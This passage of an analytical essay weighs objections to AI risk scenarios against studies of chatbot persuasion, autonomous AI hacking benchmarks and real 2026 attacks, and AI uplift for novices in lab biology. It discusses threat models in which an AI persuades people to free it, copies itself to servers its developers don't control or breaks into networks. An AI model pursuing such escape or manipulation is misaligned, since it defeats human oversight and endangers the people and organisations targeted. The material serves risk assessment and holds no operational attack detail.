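The debaters did not improve significantly after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. An ordinary AI reply ran to 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

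The machine may persuade better only because it writes faster, but people who want to persuade others have no reason to slow it down. Argyle's assessment, "likely not superhuman", has proved wrong for written conversations about policy between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and a friend or a doctor may have an advantage that no stranger can match.

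### Strong views and lasting effects

People's views on policy questions they rarely think about are easier to shift than their votes. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to Argyle, effects on opinions of candidates were several points smaller than effects on issues, and were weakest in the United States, where politics is most polarised.

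How long the effects last varies widely. Costello and his colleagues saw almost no fading after two months. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 participants, found that people became more willing to admit they might be wrong, and that this gain was intact after two weeks. Changes in political opinions fade faster. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

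The longest follow-up comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people whose attitudes they had measured, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The figure for humans fits Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero fairly well. A skilled person can shift someone's opinion in an afternoon, but the effect may be gone by election day. The AI, unlike the humans, had a small lasting effect, but its 1.9 points are on a rating scale and can't be read as 1.9% of votes. None of the chatbot experiments measured how people actually voted.

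### Persuasion outside the survey

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument, usually for money. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't. The researchers built a chatbot service resembling the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

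The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the estimated shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Covert persuasion failed mainly because the chatbot had few opportunities to attempt it. The researchers chose basic income because it touches on work and money, and they added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Those who did changed their views little, because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Users in the group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and were less willing to keep using it.

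Timing explains part of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but a user might have seen the covert arguments weeks before the measurement. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was larger, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36. Velez and colleagues also deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company willing to retrain its model might achieve more, though it would also be easier to catch.

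Their result supports the field claim, at least for ordinary chatbot use and for now. A campaign could instead pay for people's attention, as campaigns already do. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments which estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot, against $100 by traditional methods, though the traditional methods still reached large numbers of people more effectively.

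Actual elections provide weaker evidence than either side tends to suggest. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* cites the Alan Turing Institute's conclusion that there was no significant evidence of AI altering results. That is good evidence against the catastrophe some people predicted for 2024. It is little evidence for or against a one-point shift, because an election has no control group and nobody could detect an effect that small from the result.

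### What influence campaigns achieved

People who run covert propaganda have had the same trouble finding an audience. OpenAI described several such operations in May 2024. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), its investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helped them produce more material and translate it better but didn't solve the problem of distribution. Two years later the company banned accounts, probably from China, that had produced posts blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) says in its headline that the operation "achieved basically nothing".

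A more successful case came in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents. Some of the planted claims spread far enough that officials denied them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, but its AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

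NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigators found false stories in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did. The operatives told their superiors that one story had prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament, though they had a reason to exaggerate. The claims that did spread relied on the audience and credibility of a real news outlet. This evidence covers only reach, because nobody measured whether readers changed their minds.

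### From an opinion to an act

In many threat scenarios, the AI has to get a particular person to do something, such as hand over a password, but doesn't have to change anyone's opinion. The evidence on opinions is a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the conditions that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects. Opinions moved mostly among people who had opposed or doubted the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported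 it.

So the AI was mainly getting sympathisers to act, which is easier than changing opponents' minds and then getting them to act. The acts also required little sacrifice. In the comparison with canvassers, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants made a new decision about donating roughly four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier persuasion had a detectable effect.

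Nobody can ethically test whether a machine can talk people into serious harm, so the evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia that used an automated chatbot, but the scammers also prompted ChatGPT by hand, so we can't tell from this case what a chatbot could do alone. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a companion chatbot had encouraged him. He had formed the plan before he began talking to it. His case resembles the petition results in that the machine encouraged someone who was already inclined to act.

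Yudkowsky tried something closer to a threat scenario in 2002. He played a confined AI in two text conversations with people who were confident that they wouldn't let one out, and both let him out. He has never published the transcripts. He later played three more games for higher stakes and lost two. The persuader was human and there was no real danger, so the games mostly show that some people overestimate how firmly they will refuse.

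Average effects also matter less when a scenario needs only one person. If one person in 10,000 would agree to a strange request, and a machine asks 50,000 people whose answers are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, which is over 99%. Studies that find small average effects don't rule this out, because an average of zero is compatible with a few people who would say yes. But if one person in 10,000 would report the request to the police, a report is just as likely.

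The person may not need persuading. The Russian operatives in Latin America recruited local staff who, as far as OpenAI could tell, didn't know who they were working for and did their research in good faith. Yudkowsky's stranger, paid or fooled into mixing some ingredients, would be in much the same position. The objection that people's minds are hard to change doesn't apply in such cases, and matters much more for scenarios in which a person has to understand what the machine wants and agree to it anyway.

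### How the objections fared

| Objection | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a language model can't move people | Failed | Controlled experiments have repeatedly found effects |
| Language models might not have much impact on persuasion (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) | Still standing | Large effects in surveys, but none yet measured across a society |
| AI is probably not a superhuman persuader on the average political issue (Argyle, 2025) | Failed for text conversations | Models beat elite debaters and professional canvassers |
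| No persuader can move people far on matters they care about | Failed as a universal claim | Many believers in conspiracy theories moved, though views of candidates moved much less |
| Campaign contact has about zero effect on votes in US general elections (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) | Still standing | The chatbot experiments measured ratings, not votes |
| AI will not upend democracy "anytime soon" (Simon and Altay, 2025) | Still standing | It hasn't happened, but the claim has no date |
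| AI doesn't solve the problem of distribution (Nimmo, 2024) | Still standing | Planted stories spread through existing news outlets |
| A machine can't talk an unwilling person into a costly or harmful act | Still standing | Experiments have tested only cheap and harmless acts |

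## Could AI systems break into computers on their own?

An AI that can't persuade anybody to help it might still get what it needs by breaking into a computer. In some threat scenarios, an AI copies itself to servers its developers don't control, or steals the money to pay a laboratory. In others, criminals use one to shut down a hospital or a power grid. Critics have replied that language models can't hack at all, or can hack only practice targets that researchers set up.

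A vulnerability is a weakness in software, or in how somebody has set it up, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way of using it, often a short program. A one-day flaw is a publicly known vulnerability that the owner of a particular system hasn't fixed. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's makers don't know about, so there is no fix to install. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and AI systems haven't always been equally good at both.

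### Rohlf's two essays

Chris Rohlf, a security specialist, made the best-argued version of the objection in 2024, in response to two papers from the University of Illinois. In the earlier one, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a web browser so that it can act without a person's help. They gave the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, general documents on web security and tested it on 15 flaws in websites they had built for the purpose, without telling it which flaw to look for. It had five attempts at each flaw, of up to ten minutes each.

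The agent succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 flaws, and 42.7% of its attempts worked. The older GPT-3.5 succeeded on one flaw, and eight open models succeeded on none. The researchers then picked about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained and tried the agent on them. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

Two months later, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent on 15 known flaws in real software, which they reproduced on isolated machines. When the agent had the public description of a flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once in five attempts, and 40% of individual attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one.

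Rohlf replied to each paper in the month it appeared. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, Rohlf (2024) complained that the researchers hadn't compared their agent with anything else. Testers had long used ordinary tools that find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trial and error, and he thought those tools did as well or better with much less computing. The researchers had also withheld their prompts and the details of their test sites, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard the tests were. He wasn't surprised that a model could work out textbook attacks from its training data and the documents supplied. Fang and colleagues had themselves suggested that common examples in the training data explained why the agent succeeded every time on two of the easy flaws.

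Rohlf's second essay, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), made a more specific complaint. He thought the agent had probably looked up the answers. GPT-4 couldn't have memorised most of the one-day flaws, because they became public after its training data ended, but the agent could search the web. Rohlf reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long, and all linked from the flaws' entries in a US government database. As a check, he gave GPT-4 only the official description of one flaw. It failed, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits supply.

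Most of this was right as criticism of the evidence. The complaint about comparisons applies only to the first paper, since the researchers also tried two widely used scanners in the second, and these scored zero. Even that comparison was weak, because the scanners couldn't be expected to handle several of the flaws and, as Fang and colleagues acknowledged, don't exploit flaws unaided.

The word "cannot" in the headlines reads as a claim about the method, covering every agent built on a language model, but Rohlf is more careful in the essays. In February he wrote that nothing in the results convinced him of a significant new capability "just yet". In April he wrote that there was "still little evidence" that models could discover or exploit "complex or novel" flaws, and he reassured readers only about the models of the time.

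Rohlf's point about older tools also undermines the headlines. If ordinary software could already exploit these flaws without a person, then the step was possible, and the dispute was about how much a language model added. That matters for deciding whether to regulate language models, which was Rohlf's concern, but it doesn't help show that a machine can't break into a computer.

### From beginner exercises to whole networks

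Rohlf was right about the models he was describing. AISI wrote in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

By autumn 2025, some security experts thought the question was settled. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron published on Schneier on Security, lists that summer's events. In June, an AI system from the company XBOW reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a site where outsiders report flaws to companies for rewards, after submitting more than 1,000 new flaws in a few months. In August, Google announced that its Big Sleep system had found dozens of new flaws in open-source software. Schneier, Adkins and Evron conclude that agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers".

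One reader replied that language models can't reason and were only carrying out known attacks faster. The successes of 2025 don't quite refute this, because a model can find new flaws using known methods.

The systems in the essay also had a lot of specialised engineering around the model. General-purpose agents did worse. *ZeroDayBench* tested whether three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1) could find and repair 22 critical flaws that were new to them, and concluded that they were "not yet capable" of doing so on their own. Repairing software is a defender's job, so this was only an indirect test of attack.

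In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations, so that they could fix their own software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI found that it completed 73% of expert-level exercises, and no model had completed any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview also finished a 32-step simulated attack, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

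AISI updated these figures within weeks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate depends on only six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, so the exact rate is uncertain.

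Results also depend on how much computing a model can use during an attempt. The AISI paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the two simulations. Multiplying the computing by a given factor brought a roughly constant gain, with no sign of levelling off. A model's failure with little computing is therefore weak evidence that it can't do the task.

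### Could the models write exploits nobody had published?

Rohlf had suspected GPT-4 of finding its exploits on the web. *ExploitGym*, a May 2026 benchmark by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, checked for this. It contains 898 real flaws from everyday programs, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent received a flaw, a description of it and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn these into an exploit that ran code without permission. Another AI reviewed the successes and rejected any that reproduced a public exploit or used an easier flaw instead.

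Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits (17% of the total) and GPT-5.5 produced 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 produced 54, and the other four models produced at most 15 each. The researchers had turned off standard defences and the models' safeguards for these runs. Turning the defences on reduced success rates substantially, but not to zero. With OpenAI's normal filters in place, GPT-5.5 had no success using ordinary prompts.

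This test is stricter than the one in 2024, but it doesn't quite match what Rohlf had asked for, which was a model working from a description alone. These agents were given more help than that on every flaw. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can find flaws itself.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June by the research group Epoch AI, tries to separate the two skills. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It scored near the maximum on older benchmarks such as Cybench, whose scores forecasters had tried to predict, so those benchmarks could no longer show how far ahead it was. ExploitGym's creators also told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the benchmark's software flaws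 could lead to the required kind of exploit. By that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of the flaws where success was possible.

The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

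Mythos Preview's best-known disappointment was with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The model found one minor flaw and raised several false alarms in curl's code, which is among the most heavily checked in the world. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But those tools included AI scanners, which may have left few flaws to find. Stenberg's experience counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was a great leap in finding flaws, but it doesn't show that AI can't find them.

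An attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is more relevant to Rohlf's word "novel". Digital signatures prove who sent a message, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

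Nobody was using HAWK yet, so this was not a break-in. The model also had a human collaborator. But reviewers had missed the weakness for two years, so the model can't have been following a published attack on it.

### The objection moves to defended networks

By the spring of 2026, prominent sceptics generally accepted that, in tests, the models could find and exploit flaws. They doubted that this would translate into attacks on real organisations, which have security staff and software that watches for intruders.

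Some versions of this objection went beyond the evidence. AISI hadn't tested Claude Mythos on a hardened network, and said only that it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

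Practitioners were more careful. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a May Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, quotes Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep. He called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would "translate in the field". Anthony Grieco of Cisco compared an organisation using it without the right supporting software to a cyclist in a Formula One car. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, pointed out that criminals were already carrying out ransomware attacks in under an hour, mostly without AI.

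Kaiser's remark is a good reason to doubt that AI would change much for such criminals, but not to doubt that AI can carry out the attacks. The same story mentions a case Google had announced nine days earlier, in which a major crime group had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale.

Another doubt was whether the models could work without experts. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws with the new models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but that about 30% of the models' findings were false alarms. Cisco wrote that such models made confident, plausible claims that were wrong often enough to make "unreviewed output worthless". Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks noted that the need for expertise wouldn't hold attackers back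 as much, because they already know how to exploit software. Attackers can also test an exploit by trying it, while defenders have to decide which of many reports to act on.

The most detailed statement of the field claim is *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, which Jiwon Lim wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, after the Mythos announcement. Lim argued that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational" and that AI was mainly making existing kinds of attack faster, cheaper and more accessible. In November 2025, Anthropic had disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work, but Lim considered it an exception, and probably the work of a Chinese state-sponsored group. A breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 seemed more typical. One skilled person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work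 much faster across hundreds of servers, but directed every stage.

In these cases, AI helped a great deal but did little on its own. Lim was describing the situation in spring 2026, and said the gap between laboratory and field existed "for now".

### Testing against defences

Researchers then started to add the missing defences. In July, AISI reported that its staff had spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud system. AISI fixed several problems the search found, including a previously unknown configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This was a working system that nobody had weakened for the exercise, although AISI's staff guided the search.

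In September the consulting firm Booz Allen published a test of 18 models that included a defended network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, each model worked without the supporting software that usually surrounds an agent. Only Claude Mythos reached the end.

AISI followed with its own harder test on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than the 32-step simulation and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

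Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI gave the models an objective but no instructions on how to reach it. It says they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier networks. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only carry out known attacks at high speed.

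Zero Energy was still easier to break into than a well-run real network. Its machines had automated protection, but there were no human or AI staff to respond to an alarm. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The builders also made a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer couldn't do.

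Some of the differences could make real networks easier to attack than the simulation. Zorz notes that the simulation had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real networks contain and attackers often find useful. AISI also thought that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. The most serious limitation is that nobody was responding to alarms, because a model that takes 15 hours gives a security team plenty of time to notice it. On the day of the announcement, Peter Haigh wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

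### The attacks of autumn 2026

Restricting the best models gave defenders only a limited head start. In August, AISI found that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the leading closed models on short hacking tasks and about seven months behind on simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had issued a joint warning in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took it to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious users.

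At the start of November, the field claim still looked fairly strong. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining cheap open models, or access bought from illicit resellers, with agent software that security testers had built for defensive work. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.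 *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that, according to the NCSC, some attacks took services offline, while others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network that people or agents could use later.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that attackers could already get every capability the agents' tools gave them. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. That spring, Lim had described AI's effect on attackers in much the same way.

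Figures from Japan suggest a larger change. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is more than a sevenfold increase in the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures count all unauthorised access, so they can't show how much of the increase AI caused. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). These campaigns did not necessarily break into the systems they targeted.

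Rohlf had also predicted that AI would help defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers. The surge in repairs is consistent with AI helping defenders. But David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Nobody has measured the benefits to attackers and defenders on a common scale.

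### Scoring the method claim and the field claim

The method claim had already failed with the 32-step network in April 2026. The results on Zero Energy refute the narrower version of it, that language models only carry out known attacks.

The claim that AI agents work only on practice targets has failed, at least for organisations with unfixed weaknesses. The NCSC describes agents that find and exploit weaknesses in real organisations, a step that critics doubted would carry over from tests. There is still some room for dispute, because the public reports don't say how closely people supervised each attack, and people presumably chose the targets.

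The narrower claim, that an agent can't get through a well-defended network while people are watching for it, still stands. No public test has included a team that responds to alarms, and the real attacks the NCSC described were noisy and preventable.

How much protection this offers depends on the scenario. An AI that only needs somewhere to run a copy of itself can try thousands of poorly protected machines and ignore better-protected ones, but an AI that has to get into one particular bank or weapons laboratory can't choose an easier target. Each failed attempt may also alert the target's defenders.

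| Objection | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents "cannot" hack websites or exploit one-day flaws (Rohlf's headlines, 2024) | Failed | Later agents exploited real flaws without copying public exploits |
| There is little evidence that models can find or exploit complex or novel flaws (Rohlf's text, April 2024) | Held by its date | He was describing the models of the time |
| Language models only carry out known attacks faster (a reader of Schneier's essay, 2025) | Failed | Models devised and tested their own approaches on Zero Energy |
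| Success in tests won't carry over to real organisations | Failed for poorly protected ones | The NCSC reported real attacks by agents from September 2026 |
| An agent can't break into a well-defended network with people responding | Still standing | No public test or confirmed case has shown it |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" (NCSC, 2025) | Still standing | The attacks reported so far used familiar weaknesses and ordinary tools |

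## Could AI help a beginner do laboratory biology?

Unlike hacking, which an AI can do entirely in software, laboratory biology requires someone to handle living material. In one common threat scenario, a person with no scientific training asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. Critics reply that the chatbot would add little, because success depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

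The argument comes from the history of biological weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, studied states and terrorist groups that had tried to make these weapons. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argued that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. Scientists pass it on by working together, so it depends on how a programme is organised as well as who works in it.

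Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discussed AI in the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. According to George Mason University (2024), she thinks AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new tools "require new forms of expertise" to solve the problems they create. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs adds that people have said since the 1980s that each new technology would let untrained people make bioweapons, and that know-how and organisation remained the main obstacles each time.

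That record is a good reason to be sceptical of the latest warning. But a chatbot can at least try to explain why yesterday's experiment failed, which a gene-editing tool can't do, so it bears on tacit knowledge more directly than the earlier technologies did. Abi Olvera answers in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, and that no amount of reading can replace it.

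This objection contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that language models lack the practical knowledge experts use when an experiment goes wrong. The second is that a beginner with a language model still won't do much better at the bench. Written questions can test the first claim, but only a laboratory experiment can test the second.

### What the models know

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover practical problems in laboratory work and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Many include an image. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

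For comparison, expert virologists answered questions in their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. The experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts on the same questions.

The strict marking makes the experts look worse than they were. If a question has six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78^6). Someone who is right about 87% of the statements scores about 43%. So the experts may have judged about 78% of individual statements correctly and o3 about 87%, which is a smaller gap than the headline figures suggest but still a clear lead for o3.

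The official answers are probably mostly right, even though most experts disagree with them. If they were mostly wrong, it would be hard to explain why o3 agreed with them twice as often as the experts did, unless it had somehow seen them. A better objection to the test is that virologists don't normally work on a question alone for half an hour, and they would presumably do better with a week and some colleagues.

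Later models have extended the lead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the leading models at about 52%. Open models have also passed the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on a revised version of the test, using only the 107 questions that don't need an image. The best scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts. These scores aren't comparable with those on the full test, which has another 172 questions. On a related test about laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the 31% needed to beat the median expert.

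*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026), distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: expert judgement that people could write down but seldom do, physical skill, and knowledge spread across a team. The virology test covers only the first kind. Its questions are also tidier than real work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a set of 100 new tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which notes that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

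### Beginners with a model on screen

A model that can produce the right answer helps a beginner only if the beginner can get it to do so. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI than with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models helped beginners on eight sets of biology problems that can be worked on entirely at a computer. On the virology test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with the internet and several AI models, compared with 22.2% for experts. Across all the problems, the researchers describe beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%.

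Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect is much too large to dismiss. It appeared on seven of the eight sets. For the eighth, everyone had received the key research paper in advance, and AI made no clear difference. Most participants with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them.

Even so, the beginners often did worse than the models alone. They scored only 27.7% on the virology test, although they could use o3, which had scored 43.8% unaided. So some of the models' knowledge went unused even on a test that involved no lab work.

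### The trial at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the largest test of the field claim in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory attempting five tasks with low-risk materials (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Three "core" tasks were chosen to represent the skills needed to produce a virus.

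The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with some safeguards turned off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. Nobody received instructions for the tasks or any help from a person. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

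The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Five did so in the internet group and four in the AI group. The table combines this result with the success rates on each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Core task A | 55% | 69% |
| Core task B | 18% | 16% |
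| Core task C | 12% | 18% |
| Follow-up | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 27% for the AI group.

The result in the bottom row is too imprecise to show whether AI helped or hurt. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The rates they saw were much lower, and they calculate that the trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

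The rates in the table also suggest that individual ability mattered a lot. People could attempt task C only after succeeding at A. If success at B and at C had otherwise been unrelated, only 2% to 3% of each group would have completed all three. About two or three times as many did, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything. The result therefore depended heavily on which group those few people happened to be in.

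### Signs of a smaller benefit

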